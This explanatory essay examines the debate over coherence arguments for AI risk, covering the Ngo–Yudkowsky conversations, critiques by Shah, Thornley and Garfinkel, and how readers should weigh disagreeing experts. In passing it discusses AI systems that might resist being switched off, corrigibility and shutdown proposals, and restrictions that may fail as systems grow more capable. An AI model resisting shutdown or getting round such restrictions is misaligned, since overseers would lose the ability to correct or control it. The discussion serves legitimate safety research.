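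Ngo and Yudkowsky tested this idea on mathematics. Ngo expected that an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better than any human without having goals about the real world. Yudkowsky replied that theorem proving shares more with other abilities than Ngo thought, because humans prove theorems with ways of thinking they also use to chip handaxes and deal with other humans. They also pursue goals while they do it, such as proving a smaller theorem on the way to a larger one. But he granted that a non-agentic superhuman theorem prover might be much easier to build than a non-agentic scientist. A scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world, and designing an experiment is a kind of planning, because it means searching for a setup whose results depend on which hypothesis is true.

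When Ngo wanted to discuss what these tasks have in common, Yudkowsky said he hadn't had much luck explaining it to anyone. He argued that Ngo could still correct for not knowing. People who don't know what two abilities share will think them easier to separate than they are, so Ngo should expect to change his mind if he learned more. Ngo answered that there is also an opposite bias, because people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any mind that can see can also hear. Since ignorance can mislead people in either direction, pointing it out is not a reason to prefer Yudkowsky's view to Ngo's.

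### What the deeper theory predicts

Even if someone can't explain a theory, others can judge it by its predictions. Ngo proposed comparing what he and Yudkowsky expected from AI over the next few years. Later that day, Yudkowsky offered some expectations, including that it would take less than five years to get from roughly human-level AI to AI that would destroy the world if someone scaled it up, though he held this view less firmly than some of his others. But this is mainly a prediction about the speed of progress, and someone who thought coherence theorems were worthless could make it too.

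Yudkowsky said that "there is very very little which my model of intelligence rules out". He thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could even build a superintelligence that believes two plus two is five. His claims are about what developers will find first using something like present methods. They are therefore forecasts about training, which can turn out to be wrong and which no coherence theorem can establish.

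Yudkowsky did point to one past success. In a 2008 debate, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI to need separate training for many specific domains, while Yudkowsky argued that abilities would carry over across domains. GPT-3, released in 2020, had a simpler design and generalized more widely than even Yudkowsky had argued for. Ngo agreed that GPT-3 was evidence for Yudkowsky's position over Hanson's. But he also took it as some evidence against reasoning and goals coming together, since GPT-3 could do some reasoning tasks without being very agentic. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 relied on a huge number of memorized, shallow patterns, and he suspected that adding more layers to such a model would not be enough to produce a true general intelligence.

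Ngo and Yudkowsky both accepted advance predictions as a standard. In another of the 2021 conversations, they discussed whether GPT-3 supported other researchers' views. Yudkowsky counted it as some evidence for Dario Amodei's views, because Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, seemed to have made "something like an advance prediction about it". Ngo then asked whether Yudkowsky had made any advance predictions himself between about 2008 and 2015.

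When Ngo and Yudkowsky considered several topics at the start of their second conversation, Ngo suggested looking into what Yudkowsky means by utility functions, though he thought this was probably of secondary importance. One reader of their exchange had the impression that Yudkowsky leaned toward saying utility theory makes nontrivial predictions and Ngo leaned toward saying it doesn't.

Another participant answered the reader with a class of predictions, in the spirit of Wentworth's bacterium example, about how a cell trades off resources such as energy, amino acids and membrane lipids. The participant knew of no experiments that had tested them, so they were true advance predictions and in principle meet Ngo's demand. But evolution has been removing waste from bacteria for billions of years, so a positive result would be weak evidence of how far a few months of training push a neural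 network in that direction.

Yudkowsky believes there is a deeper theory, so he isn't moved when critics find gaps in particular theorems. His belief doesn't give anyone else the same reason for confidence. He may have noticed something real that is hard to put into words, as experts often do, but in 2021 neither his explanations nor his predictions gave Ngo a good way to check.

### What Yudkowsky may have wanted the argument for

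Shah proposed a more practical explanation in a discussion of Ngo's 2019 post. He thought Yudkowsky made the argument primarily because it gives grounds to reject every proposal for making AI safe that leaves the AI's utility function alone. If intelligence guarantees expected utility maximization, then developers can influence only a superintelligent AI's utility function, because mathematics fixes everything else about it.

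On this reading, the argument doesn't have to show that AI will be dangerous. A developer could still avoid dangerous instrumental goals by choosing exactly the right utility function. Shah pointed out that MIRI had tried this in its work on corrigibility, which means designing an AI to accept correction and not resist being shut down. The reading also helps explain the intense interest in Thornley's shutdown proposal, which relies on agents with preferential gaps, because no single utility function can represent such an agent.

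Used this way, however, the argument has the same weakness as before. Suppose developers add a filter that blocks some of an AI's actions. By Shah's construction, the AI's behavior maximizes one utility function before the change and another afterwards. The filter therefore counts as changing the utility function, and so does any other method that changes the AI's behavior. The test can rule out a proposal only if someone first restricts what the utility function can be about.

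Yudkowsky also probably didn't apply such a test strictly. One participant in the discussion pointed Shah to passages on Arbital that describe exceptions. For example, a system might not look coherent if developers made it powerful by running a fixed set of algorithms with enormous computing power and prevented it from improving itself. Shah became somewhat less confident, noting that people don't usually call the opposite of a theorem merely "unlikely" and then describe how it could come true. But he said he would still bet at even odds that he had the gist of Yudkowsky's view, if the bet could be settled.

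The 2021 conversations contain more evidence against the strict version. Ngo and Yudkowsky talked about limiting how much a system can attend to at once, and raising the limit only as far as a task requires. Such a limit isn't a choice of utility function in any ordinary sense. Yudkowsky called it one of several obvious tactics for reducing the danger, though he didn't think all of them together would make a powerful system safe.

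There is a simpler possibility, which is that coherence was never the foundation of his case. In the comments on his post, Garfinkel quoted a list that Yudkowsky drew up in 2016, the year of the lecture, for the economist Bryan Caplan. It asks which of these claims Caplan denies:

- An intelligent system can have almost any compact goal.
- An AI doesn't have to hate people to harm them, because it can use the atoms they are made of for something else.
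- AI systems may gain capabilities very quickly, or end up far more capable than others.

Yudkowsky said that these claims together make unfriendly AI a critical problem. Coherence isn't one of them, though it could support the claim about atoms, which presupposes an AI that pursues some goal efficiently.

This fits a request he attached to the conversations with Ngo. He asked people not to summarize them by naming his "main idea" or "key point", because what he says depends on what the other person finds hard to accept. Some people once doubted that superintelligence was possible at all, and others later had trouble accepting other claims. In the 2016 lecture, he explained to newcomers why the field talks about utility functions. He may have started with coherence because it answered their likely question, in which case Garfinkel's guess that the lecture contained his strongest arguments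 would be slightly wrong.

### A claim that few people checked

Thornley's review of the cited theorems raises the possibility that people kept repeating a claim about them without looking them up. The claim also changed as it moved between fields. Thornley observes that authors outside AI safety often use money pumps to argue that agents are rationally required to satisfy an axiom. Inside AI safety, people use the same arguments to predict that sufficiently advanced AI systems will satisfy it. This prediction also assumes that advanced systems will be rational in the philosophers' sense. A reader who knows that serious philosophers defend the requirement could easily think the prediction is equally well supported.

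This probably explains much of the argument's popularity. Shah believed the argument from intelligence before he examined it, and he knew the field far better than most readers of introductory material. But it doesn't explain why some people defended coherence arguments in 2022 and afterwards. Habryka had spent hours on the question, Wentworth proves theorems about it, and Yudkowsky replied to Thornley directly.

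People can also repeat criticism without checking it. Garfinkel used Shah's post as evidence that Yudkowsky had made a mistake, without considering the reading that Shah later suggested. Garfinkel had warned readers that he was summarizing long works he hadn't fully read, and he put the chance that he would want to correct something at roughly 50%. The people who told Shah "I thought you thought utility functions are fake" had also remembered a cruder claim than the one he made.

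### What is verbal and what is not

A disagreement is merely verbal if both sides predict the same behavior from a system. Suppose an AI works on a project for a month, finishes it and stops. One researcher might call it coherent because it kept to its task, and another might deny this because it values time differently in its next project. They agree about what the AI does, but they would have a substantive disagreement if only one of them expected it to resist being switched off after two weeks.

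By this standard, much of the dispute is about what words mean. Garfinkel and Habryka used "coherence argument" for different things. Shah said he didn't know what "optimized" was supposed to mean in Yudkowsky's claim, since a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route is already highly optimized. One forum writer has warned that arguments for AI risk often conflate several meanings of "coherence". The writer also thinks people have probably made a serious mistake if they argue that the first very advanced AI won't be coherent and take this to be a good argument against AI risk.

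Grace concluded that she and Shah disagree about more than the term "goal-directed", because the two sides expect different things to happen in the physical world. In the 2022 discussion, Garfinkel put the probability of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits, while Habryka put the probability of doom from AI above 50%. Neither thinks the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem establishes the danger, so a gap that large must come from different expectations about AI itself.

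The table shows where different beliefs about coherence would lead to different predictions. Yudkowsky's views are closer to the middle column and Ngo's to the right-hand column, though neither is confident about every entry in his column.

| Situation | If effective abilities come as a package | If they can come apart |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train an AI only to answer scientific questions, and it becomes better than any human | It can readily turn its abilities to goals in the world | It lacks traits that training never rewarded, such as long-term memory or awareness of itself |
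| Developers train an agent on tasks that last hours or days | It can keep to a goal for much longer | After a week or a month it forgets what it was doing |
| Developers restrict a system's attention or the subjects it learns about | The restrictions fail as the system becomes more capable | The restrictions keep working well above human level |
| A capable system has drives that conflict | It resolves most of the conflicts | It does well at each task and leaves them in place |

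Ngo and Yudkowsky were fairly close when they discussed specific numbers for how far abilities extend beyond training. Yudkowsky recalled that researchers had trained a language model called Transformer-XL to attend to about 380 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and found that it could handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by this tenfold increase. Yudkowsky said that, having seen it, he wouldn't be surprised by a hundredfold one. Ngo said he would be a little surprised by that but assumed it would happen eventually.

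Today's leading models are a poor test of these predictions. Ngo expected an agent to lose track of long projects if nobody had trained it to keep track of them, and developers have since trained agents to do so. They also train the same general models on mathematics, science and practical tasks, so a model's success at mathematics doesn't show what mathematical training alone would have produced. Researchers could test the predictions better by deliberately limiting the training. They could train an agent only on tasks of up to an hour and test it on tasks a hundred times as long, or train a model only on formal proofs and see whether a little extra training makes it pursue goals in other domains.

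## How much the disagreement should count as evidence

Most readers can't settle the dispute about coherence arguments for themselves, but they can ask what to infer from able people having studied these arguments for years and taking them seriously. People defer when they let someone else's judgment influence their beliefs or decisions beyond the arguments they have checked themselves. Deference is often sensible, as when a patient trusts a doctor, but it is harder to do well when the experts disagree and have learned from one another.

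### What an endorsement supports

A researcher who speaks well of a coherence argument could be supporting any of three claims:

- The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises.
- The argument matters to the case for AI risk. Someone who understood it fully would become noticeably more confident that advanced AI will be dangerous.
- The conclusion is true for other reasons. Advanced AI will pursue goals in dangerous ways, whether or not the theorems help to show this.

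An argument can be valid even if we have no reason to expect its premises to be true of future AI systems. For example, if an AI wants only money and would lose money by being switched off, then it has a reason to resist. That inference is valid, but it gives no reason to expect an AI that wants only money.

A conclusion can also be true when the argument for it fails. Shah rejects the argument from intelligence but expects people to build goal-directed systems anyway, so his opinion counts against the argument and in favor of part of its conclusion. Habryka's remark that coherence arguments are valid and central is evidence for both claims. His high probability of doom is an opinion about the conclusion, and he could have reached it in many ways. A list of prominent researchers who fear advanced AI therefore gives little information about whether coherence arguments are good.

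In the calculations below, the argument "carries real weight" if it matters to the case for AI risk in the sense just described.

### Disagreement between equals

Two friends who are equally good at judging horse races watch a close finish. One is confident that Horse A won, and the other is equally confident that Horse B did. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) defends the equal weight view, which says that each should now think the other just as likely to be right. Suppose instead that you were 70% confident of being right whenever you and your friend disagreed. After 100 disagreements, you would expect to have been right about 70 times, and you would conclude that you were the better judge. Elga considers this absurd, because you would have reached that conclusion without learning the result of any race.

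His general rule also covers people who aren't equals. You set aside your own reasoning about the question, estimate how likely each person is to be right in a disagreement of this kind, and weigh their opinions accordingly. A reader who knows little about decision theory should expect to be wrong in most disagreements about it with Thornley or Wentworth. When those two disagree with each other, a reader with no prior reason to favor either should consider them equally likely to be right.

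Thomas Kelly's *The epistemic significance of disagreement* (2005) defends a very different answer. Kelly argues that when two people draw different conclusions from the same evidence, which of them is reasonable typically depends on which conclusion the evidence supports. The person who has evaluated the evidence correctly may keep their conclusion.

Kelly later moved toward a compromise. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly 2011) describes a mathematician who proves a long-standing conjecture and shows the proof to one colleague after another. Each independently and wrongly decides that the proof is unsound. It would still be unreasonable for the mathematician to remain practically certain. Kelly adds that a genuine proof is such strong evidence that one colleague's mistake doesn't cancel it. On this "total evidence view", people should weigh the original evidence together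 with the evidence that other people's opinions provide.

Suppose one researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that the coherence argument tells us something significant about the goals of future AI systems, another thinks the chance is 20%, and the evidence they share supports 20%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. On the total evidence view, both should end up between 20% and 50%, because the shared evidence still counts.

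Kelly also objects that the equal weight view makes confidence too easy to acquire. Suppose the evidence supports only 30% confidence in a claim, but one person misreads it as supporting 70% and another as supporting 90%. On the equal weight view, they would both be entitled to 80% confidence after learning of each other's views. This could easily happen to two newcomers who both misunderstood the same introductory lecture. *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* grants that the case is more complicated when someone has misjudged the evidence, but tentatively defends equal weight even then.

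This dispute matters less to an outsider than to the researchers. Kelly agrees that someone whose only relevant evidence is the opinions of several equally qualified people should give each opinion the same weight, and a reader who can't assess any of the arguments is in that position.

Few readers are that helpless, however. If a friend says each person's share of a restaurant bill is $450, and the whole bill is less than that, you can dismiss the answer however good your friend usually is at arithmetic. Parts of the coherence dispute are nearly as easy to check. The proof that any behavior maximizes some utility function takes a few lines, and anyone who has followed it has better evidence than a poll of researchers. The same is true of Thornley's demonstration that an agent can escape the two-swap trap without ranking all its options. Researchers' opinions should count for more on whether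 training will make AI systems coherent, because there is much less direct evidence about that.

Elga thinks that people in real disputes rarely consider each other equally likely to be right. He imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants, so Ann already expects Beth to be wrong about abortion. Yudkowsky and Ngo are in a similar position. They also disagree about whether the abilities of effective minds come as a package, so each has reason, given his own views, to discount the other's opinion about coherence. An outsider with no view on that question has no such reason to discount either of them.

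A reader also can't choose between these philosophical positions by deferring to philosophers. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, points out that a rule of always moving toward the views of trusted advisers can become incoherent when the advisers reject the rule. The rule needs an exception for disagreements about how to respond to disagreement.

### Five endorsements or one

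Suppose that a reader starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the argument carries real weight, then learns that five researchers endorse it. Assume that each endorsement is twice as likely if the argument carries real weight as it would be otherwise. The calculation is easiest with odds. A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, and each independent endorsement doubles the first number:

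3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 96

The odds are now 96 to 7, a probability of about 93%. But if four of the researchers are only repeating what the fifth told them, the five endorsements count as one. The odds are then 6 to 7, or about 46%.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives a proof that repetition adds nothing. Imagine a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, you can be sure that a follower will agree with it whether it is true or false, so the agreement can't help you to tell which. The general rule is to multiply the odds by

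P(follower agrees | guru endorses the claim and it is true) / P(follower agrees | guru endorses the claim and it is false)

For a blind follower, this ratio is 1 divided by 1, or 1. It is also 1 for someone who agrees 80% of the time whether or not the guru is right. It is above 1 only for someone who is less likely to agree when the guru is wrong, for example because they check the guru's reasons.

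Suppose that four of the five researchers learned the argument from the fifth but examined it critically. Each would endorse it 80% of the time if it carried real weight and 60% of the time if it didn't, so each endorsement multiplies the odds that it does by 4/3. If the researchers don't tend to make the same mistakes, the reader should end up about 73% confident that the argument carries real weight.

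Some philosophers reject Goldman's principle. *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that it is not true in general and that the proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett discusses a related objection from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey that people who copy an opinion may first have judged whether its source is reliable. In Barnett's example, Chad copies Beth's answer in a logic exam after deciding that she is good at logic. His agreement is some evidence for her answer because it shows that he judged her reliable. But if you already knew that, you learn nothing more when he copies the answer. Similarly, a reader who already knows that someone trusts Yudkowsky should ask whether that person would have noticed if the coherence argument were bad.

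Barnett's own test is whether one could have predicted the agreement in advance. Agreement between two people who have never met can still be predictable if they use the same method. Suppose Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people do it by their strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the two answers are equally likely to be right, because the millions all used the same method.

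Many people have learned the coherence argument through the same few money-pump examples, in which completeness looks harmless. So even researchers who had never heard of one another could overlook the same gap, as Omohundro did in his proof.

Selection can also make agreement predictable. In the discussion of Garfinkel's post, one commenter pointed out that Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, had reached views on AI risk very similar to Yudkowsky's. Another replied that this wasn't much independent evidence, because someone who disagreed would be unlikely to become MIRI's director. Suppose people at an organization would endorse the coherence argument 90% of the time if it carried real weight and 75% of the time if it didn't. Five endorsements from them, even if reached independently, would raise a 30% probability that the argument carries real weight to only about 52%.

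The same discounts apply to the critics. Garfinkel's post relies on Shah's objection and mentions a prominent researcher whom the objection convinced. If neither Garfinkel nor that researcher had examined the objection critically, the three would count as one critic. The table assumes that each independent criticism is twice as likely if the argument does not carry real weight as if it does, and that the reader starts at 30% in every case.

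| Opinions the reader hears | All independent | One source on each side |
|---|---|---|
| Five endorsements | 93% | 46% |
| Three criticisms | 5% | 18% |
| All eight | 63% | 30% |

A reader who discounts only one side can reach almost any answer. Counting the endorsements as five and the criticisms as one gives 87%, while counting the endorsements as one and the criticisms as three gives 10%.

The real situation is somewhere between the two columns. Many people learned the argument from Yudkowsky, but Habryka and Wentworth have examined it for themselves, so their endorsements are at least partly independent. Among the critics, Dreier and Shah separately reached much the same objection. Thornley questions completeness and Bales questions how much an agent loses by being inconsistent, so a mistake in Shah's reasoning wouldn't undermine their objections. But even if all these criticisms are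 correct, they don't refute the argument from usefulness, which doesn't derive goals from theorems. Nobody knows the true ratios, so the percentages show only how much the answer depends on which researchers checked which arguments for themselves.

### Whether to defer to Yudkowsky

Goldman lists other evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts, including their credentials, signs of bias, and whether one of them answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. By this last standard, Thornley did well in his exchange with Yudkowsky, who never explained how the agent in Thornley's post was dominated. But this is weak evidence, since people leave forum discussions for many reasons.

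Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. A novice often can't judge a claim when an expert makes it but can do so later. Very few people in 2000 could have said whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell.

Garfinkel's complaint about coherence was part of a case of this kind. *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* also describes some older predictions:

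- By 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology no later than 2010 and thought it would lead to human extinction by default.
- In 2001, he apparently expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In 2008, he imagined a small team creating such an AI in a basement without much computing power. Progress since then has depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

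Garfinkel called the examples cherry-picked and said that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. He still thought Yudkowsky tended to make dramatic, overconfident predictions, and that this at least cancels out the advantage of having probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else. He later added that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true, because pioneers can become attached to their ideas and some are early because they were too confident.

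These examples bear only indirectly on coherence, because someone who is bad at predicting dates can still be good at recognizing which theorems matter. They are more relevant to Yudkowsky's expectation that strong optimization will produce coherent systems, which is also a forecast about technology.

Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but called it "transparently false" that Yudkowsky deserves no more deference than other smart people who have spent a reasonable amount of time on the subject. Ngo argued that most of those people have no comparable list of mistakes because they never made big claims. He thought deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously. He also objected to deferring on one question at a time, since an expert's answers depend on one another as parts of a worldview. He would instead work out which policy follows from each worldview,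 then look for a compromise between the policies.

Ngo worked out a calculation for an example that Shah had raised, an imaginary organization that would help Yudkowsky work more effectively. Suppose that its value depends mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are right. Yudkowsky gives them a 90% chance, while Ngo and everyone else give them 10%. Someone who pays no special attention to Yudkowsky will use a figure of about 0.1. Someone else might halve Yudkowsky's 90% to correct for overconfidence, then give the result 30% of the total weight:

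0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

The organization now looks about twice as valuable. Ngo considered this a small difference, given how uncertain such projects are.

Shah thought that the differences could be far larger. Preventing a pandemic that would wipe out humanity makes a difference in only one case in 10,000 if AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, but in more than half of cases if the risk from AI is below 50%. (Shah had only heard second-hand that the 99.99% figure was Yudkowsky's.) He also thought Ngo's way of calculating would give wrong results in other cases. If one person is 70% confident that the supporters of a deworming charity are right and another is 50% confident, it doesn't follow that their estimates of the charity's value differ by a factor of only 1.4.

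Shah later restated Ngo's proposal as choosing a panel of experts, giving each a weight, and dividing one's resources among their recommendations in proportion to those weights. He found this reasonable but said the weights would still matter a great deal, since reducing one expert's weight from 0.5 to 0.3 moves 20% of the resources. Ngo expected compromise to soften the effect, because one can follow Yudkowsky's worldview on the few decisions it treats as crucial and other worldviews on the rest. Shah answered that money and time are useful under any worldview, so giving more to one still leaves less for the others.

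They also disagreed about how to weight experts' opinions. Shah considered an expert's stated beliefs a weak guide, though fairly easy to check. He thought the quality of their past advice would be a better guide but very hard to assess. Ngo put less trust in stated probabilities. Some people report what they think of the arguments, while others report what they believe after taking everyone else's opinion into account. The second habit makes people sound better calibrated, but deferring to them is another way to count one source twice, because a cautious researcher's 30% may already include both Yudkowsky's opinion and Shah's.

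How much the disagreement should count depends on what the reader has to decide. A student choosing what to study needs only a modest chance that the theorems are important, so Yudkowsky's interest in them is reason enough to spend a week on them. Shah's point is more relevant to a funder dividing $1 million between research on goal-directed AI and work on other dangers. If the funder raises the weight of a worldview that favors the first kind of research from 0.3 to 0.5, that research gets $200,000 more. Ngo's warning about isolated questions applies to both the student and the funder. Yudkowsky's confidence in coherence depends on his belief in a deeper theory of effective minds, so it would be odd to adopt his confidence while rejecting the theory.

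### The lack of survey evidence

No survey seems to have asked AI researchers whether they accept coherence arguments, and there seem to be no good figures on how many of them expect advanced AI to be goal-directed. Garfinkel had to guess how widely alignment researchers shared his opinion of Shah's critique. The published debate comes from people who cared enough about the subject to write about it, so they may not be typical.

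Surveys of AI researchers cover when AI will reach certain abilities or how likely a catastrophe is more often than they cover coherence. Someone who gives a high probability of catastrophe might be thinking of coherence, misuse, careless companies or flaws in current training methods. The closest thing to a poll about coherence is Sohl-Dickstein's ranking exercise, but its raters judged existing animals, institutions and AI models rather than an argument about future machines.

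A better survey would ask separately whether the argument from intelligence is valid, whether coherence adds anything to the case for AI risk, and whether the respondent expects advanced AI to be goal-directed anyway. It would also ask how respondents formed their opinions, including whose writing persuaded them and whether they worked through any of the proofs. If 500 researchers endorsed the argument but had all taken it from one essay without checking it, their agreement would add no evidence beyond the essay itself.
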